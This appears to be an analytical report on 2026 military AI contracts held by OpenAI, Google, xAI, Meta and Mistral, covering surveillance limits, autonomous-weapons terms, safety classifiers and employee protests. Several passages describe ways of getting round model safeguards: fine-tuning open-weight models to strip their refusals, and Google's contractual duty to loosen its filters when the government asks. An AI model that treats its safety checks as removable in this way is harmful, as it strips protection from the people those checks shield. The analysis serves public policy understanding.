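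OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, hours after Defense Secretary Hegseth announced the boycott of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk*. The next day it published excerpts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and on 2 March it added an amendment. OpenAI listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. The contract itself permits "all lawful purposes", and most of its limits refer to existing law and Pentagon policy.

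### Two tests of the wording

A good test of the surveillance terms is whether they would stop an agency from profiling people in a port city using records bought from data brokers. If a contract says only "any lawful use", the agency may go ahead, because the Pentagon considers such purchases lawful. OpenAI's February wording would hardly have stopped it either, because it ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information only in line with the same laws, which do not restrict such purchases.

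The March amendment goes further by prohibiting "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, expressly including the use of purchased personal data. An agency that profiled the whole city would break the contract even if the profiling was legal. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. That would seem to exclude the Defense Intelligence Agency from using them, which used to buy Americans' phone locations.

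The amendment covers only intentional surveillance, so it would not apply to an agent that looks into a contractor's debts and happens to return records of his wife's medical purchases too. It also begins with the words "consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could try to use to narrow the rest.

Under OpenAI's contract, its system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, does not require a human decision for each attack. If senior officials had approved a drone swarm with orders to destroy any tank that crosses a bridge, the contract would probably allow the system to direct it, as would a clause permitting "any lawful use".

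OpenAI took a similar position in its July principles, writing that appropriate human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People must make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints. The principles subject targeting work to "heightened scrutiny" but do not rule it out. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applies these principles to its existing Pentagon work and calls them consistent with the February red lines. OpenAI's red line on weapons is therefore looser than Anthropic's, which rules out any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself.

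OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power such a weapon because they run only in the cloud, and a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. Depending on the cloud is an obstacle for a small drone whose signal is jammed, but a model in a data centre could still choose the target for a missile that only flies to given coordinates.

OpenAI also says that a later change in the law would not loosen its terms, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. The published text does cite the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the clause on human control refers to whatever Pentagon policy requires, without a date. The White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive in 2026, which could change what that clause requires.

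### Are OpenAI's safeguards for show?

In a memo to staff that The Information reported in early March, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards largely "safety theater" and said that OpenAI had accepted the deal to placate its employees. He was writing as a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, and he later apologised for the memo's tone.

OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. Its safety software includes classifiers, programs that sort requests and can detect forbidden ones. OpenAI says that running this software itself lets it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. It also says it could end the contract over a violation.

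If the description is accurate, OpenAI has an advantage over Anthropic, which could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. But The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect any proof, and the public still has none. The government withheld the section on system oversight from the contract documents it released, and OpenAI has not said whether its software has ever blocked a military request. Even a yearly count of blocked requests would help.

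Monitoring also cannot prohibit a use that the contract allows. A classifier could alert OpenAI to the tank swarm, but if the contract allows the swarm, OpenAI would have no violation to act on. The company may also have less power to intervene than before, because under the presidential memorandum of June 2026, a stricter classifier might count as a modification that needs government approval.

### Google's pledge and its new contract

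Google's position has changed more than OpenAI's. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, and the company let the contract lapse. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. On 4 February 2025 Google removed both pledges.

Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, co-wrote the post announcing the change. Turner, a research scientist who resigned, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Hassabis later told staff that nothing had changed about the principles. Turner says that Google now asks whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh the harms". This test can still stop a project, but outsiders cannot predict which ones it will stop.

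Google withdrew from the Pentagon's contest for voice-directed drone swarms in February 2026, apparently because of an ethics review. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but internal records showed that the withdrawal followed the review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, which cites Bloomberg.

On 27 April Google amended its Pentagon contract to cover classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that the amendment includes API access, which lets the Pentagon's own software send requests to Google's models. The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose".

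eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the limits from The Information's reporting. The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home, or for autonomous weapons, without "appropriate human oversight and control". The phrase "should not" states an expectation, and the last words weaken it further. One could even read them as accepting mass surveillance if a person supervises it. The contract adds that Google has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.

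Google must also help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI takes this to mean that Google would have to remove a technical safeguard that blocks a lawful use. If an officer asked for a list of everyone at a funeral and the model refused, the Pentagon could tell Google to make the model comply, provided Pentagon lawyers considered the request lawful. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own safeguards.

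*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Bullock also found no binding guarantee on domestic surveillance like the one OpenAI seemed to have obtained. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee. *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (Axios, 2026) reported that Google told reporters it was committed to the "consensus" against both uses without appropriate human oversight. Google's contract does not bind the Pentagon to that commitment.

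### xAI, Meta and Mistral

xAI seems to have asked for the least. In February 2026 an official said that one developer had already accepted "all lawful use" at every classification level, and a source identified it as xAI in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. The company did not respond to questions. Its owner, Elon Musk, has attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke" for their approach to safety.

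Meta's Llama models are open-weight, meaning that Meta publishes their parameters. The acceptable use policy in their licence bans military use, but in November 2024 Meta announced an exception for US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. It later extended the exception to several allies. Scale AI, which leads Thunderforge, built a version of Llama for military planners and analysts.

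The French company Mistral also publishes many of its models, some under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict what people use them for. In 2025 it announced a partnership with Helsing, a German maker of military drones and AI. The French armed forces ministry then signed a framework agreement that lets the forces run Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure. The main attraction for France is independence, since neither an American supplier nor the American government could cut off access. Because the forces would run the models themselves, Mistral would also have little chance to see how they use them.

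| Developer | Surveillance of its own citizens | Autonomous weapons | Who judges compliance | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Contract bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including with bought data | Contract bars them only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | The Pentagon in daily use; OpenAI can end the contract over a violation | Some use, by its own account |
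| Google | "Should not", with no binding duty | "Should not", with no binding duty | The Pentagon; Google has no veto | Undisclosed |
| xAI | No known limit beyond the law | No known limit beyond the law | Probably the Pentagon | Undisclosed |
| Meta (Llama) | Licence forbids unlawful use | Licence bans military use, with exceptions for the US and allies | In practice, the user | Nothing, when users run the model themselves |

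### Why open-weight models weaken every policy

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor requests, close an account or change the model. Once it publishes the parameters, it can do none of this to downloaded copies. Users can also train the model further, which can remove its refusals with a small fraction of the original training compute. The developer is left with the licence, which it can enforce only against someone it can identify and take to court.

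Reuters reported in November 2024 that a group including researchers from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science had trained an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They called the result ChatBIT and described it in their paper as a tool for processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta said that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy, but Meta had no way to take the model back.

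Meta announced its exception for the US military a few days later. Until then, its ban on military use had probably held back American contractors more than the Chinese army, because contractors respect licences to avoid being sued.

China's own open-weight models have since made Llama less important to its military. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that permits any use. In October 2025 Reuters described military research and procurement notices that referred to DeepSeek. In one project, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take human planners 48 hours.

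These cases show research and interest more than use in combat. ChatBIT used a small model that was already out of date, and the Xi'an figure measures how fast the assessments were, not how accurate. But the cases do show that a usage policy cannot stop a determined army from using a model once it is published.

The Pentagon can use open-weight models too. Reflection, one of its eight suppliers for classified work, is a start-up building open-source AI, according to DW. If the Pentagon runs such a model itself, it can remove its refusals without asking the developer. Staff who need the most capable model may still depend on a company that doesn't release its weights, so usage policies matter most where open-weight models are clearly worse.

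### What staff opposition changed

In late February 2026, more than 500 employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their chief executives to stand with Anthropic, according to a post in IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal*. On 13 March, employees of both companies filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit in a personal capacity. Turner describes them as writing as experts who considered Anthropic's technical and policy concerns legitimate, despite working for its competitors. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed the brief.

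The court ruled for the Pentagon in September despite the brief. The brief may have delayed Google's deal. Turner quotes a March New York Times report in which a former official said the brief had added to some officials' fear that Google might back out again, as it had in 2018. But Google signed about six weeks after the brief.

Turner had also proposed a compromise in a 25-page plan for an internal body that would review military contracts and advise Google on them. Google's cloud business would have held two of its seven seats, and the body could have delayed a deal by at most ten days. If executives overruled it, a yearly report to AI staff would have disclosed that. Hassabis passed the plan to senior policy staff, but Turner never received an assessment of it. Since the body could not have blocked military decisions, the Pentagon would have had little reason to call it a veto.

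More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against the classified deal in April, and the total later grew to around a thousand. Many at DeepMind learned of the deal from the news. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reported that Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, dismissed the deal's limits as "meaningless weasel words". In May, DeepMind's UK staff began a campaign for what would be the first union at a frontier AI developer, according to Nolan (2026) in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*.

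*‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned in June over the military contracts. Kirsch resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) covers the resignation of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who also left in October. She had been on leave since Google signed the contract. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its principles and gives employees ways to raise concerns, according to *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026). Dean had left by August, but no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon.

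None of this is known to have changed Google's contract. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Project Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. Google's position had also changed since 2018, when it was the company with the Maven contract. In 2026 it could say that several competitors had already accepted similar terms.

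Opposition achieved more at OpenAI. After its February deal, employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Chief executive Sam Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it. An amendment on 2 March, three days after the signing, banned profiling Americans from bought data. Public criticism probably contributed to the amendment, but it is unclear how much of the pressure came from staff and how much from customers.

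### Does refusing only hand over the work?

Executives and engineers who favour military contracts often argue that if a careful developer refuses, the military will buy from a less careful one, so the refusal protects nobody. Project Maven seems to support this argument. After Google left, Palantir took over the work, which has grown into a $13 billion programme.

The events of 2026 support the first half of the argument, that the work will continue. Most of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Claude by September, and Vincent reported that the Maven part had moved months earlier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster. He had reason to present the change as a success, but there is no sign that the Pentagon gave up any important use of AI because Anthropic refused.

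The evidence only partly supports the second half, that the new supplier will be less careful. OpenAI's amended contract explicitly mentions purchased data, and if OpenAI describes its monitoring accurately, it can notice misuse that Anthropic would have missed. However, its limit on weapons is looser, and xAI has no known limits beyond the law. When several models are available, the least restrictive one may also determine what staff can do in practice, because the officer can try Grok if ChatGPT declines to compile the list of funeral guests.

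Anthropic's refusal also had effects that the argument leaves out. Replacing Anthropic took more than six months, and a senior official had conceded in advance that it would be massively disruptive. Without the dispute, OpenAI would have had much less reason to publish its terms or to tighten them within days. But Google still agreed to weaker limits two months later, and it drew less public criticism.

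The argument also assumes that each company's choice does not affect the others. In February only xAI had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for classified work, and people close to the talks told Axios it was far from clear that OpenAI and Google would. If both had refused, the Pentagon would have had to choose between accepting some limits and relying on Grok and open-weight models. That would have revived the worry about a few companies setting national policy.

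A more modest reason to stay is that a company with a contract can influence how the military uses its models. Google's record is mixed evidence for this. Its ethics review apparently stopped the drone project, whose purpose was clear before any work began. But under the classified contract, the Pentagon does not have to tell Google the purpose of each use, so the same reviewers may never learn of a project they would have stopped.
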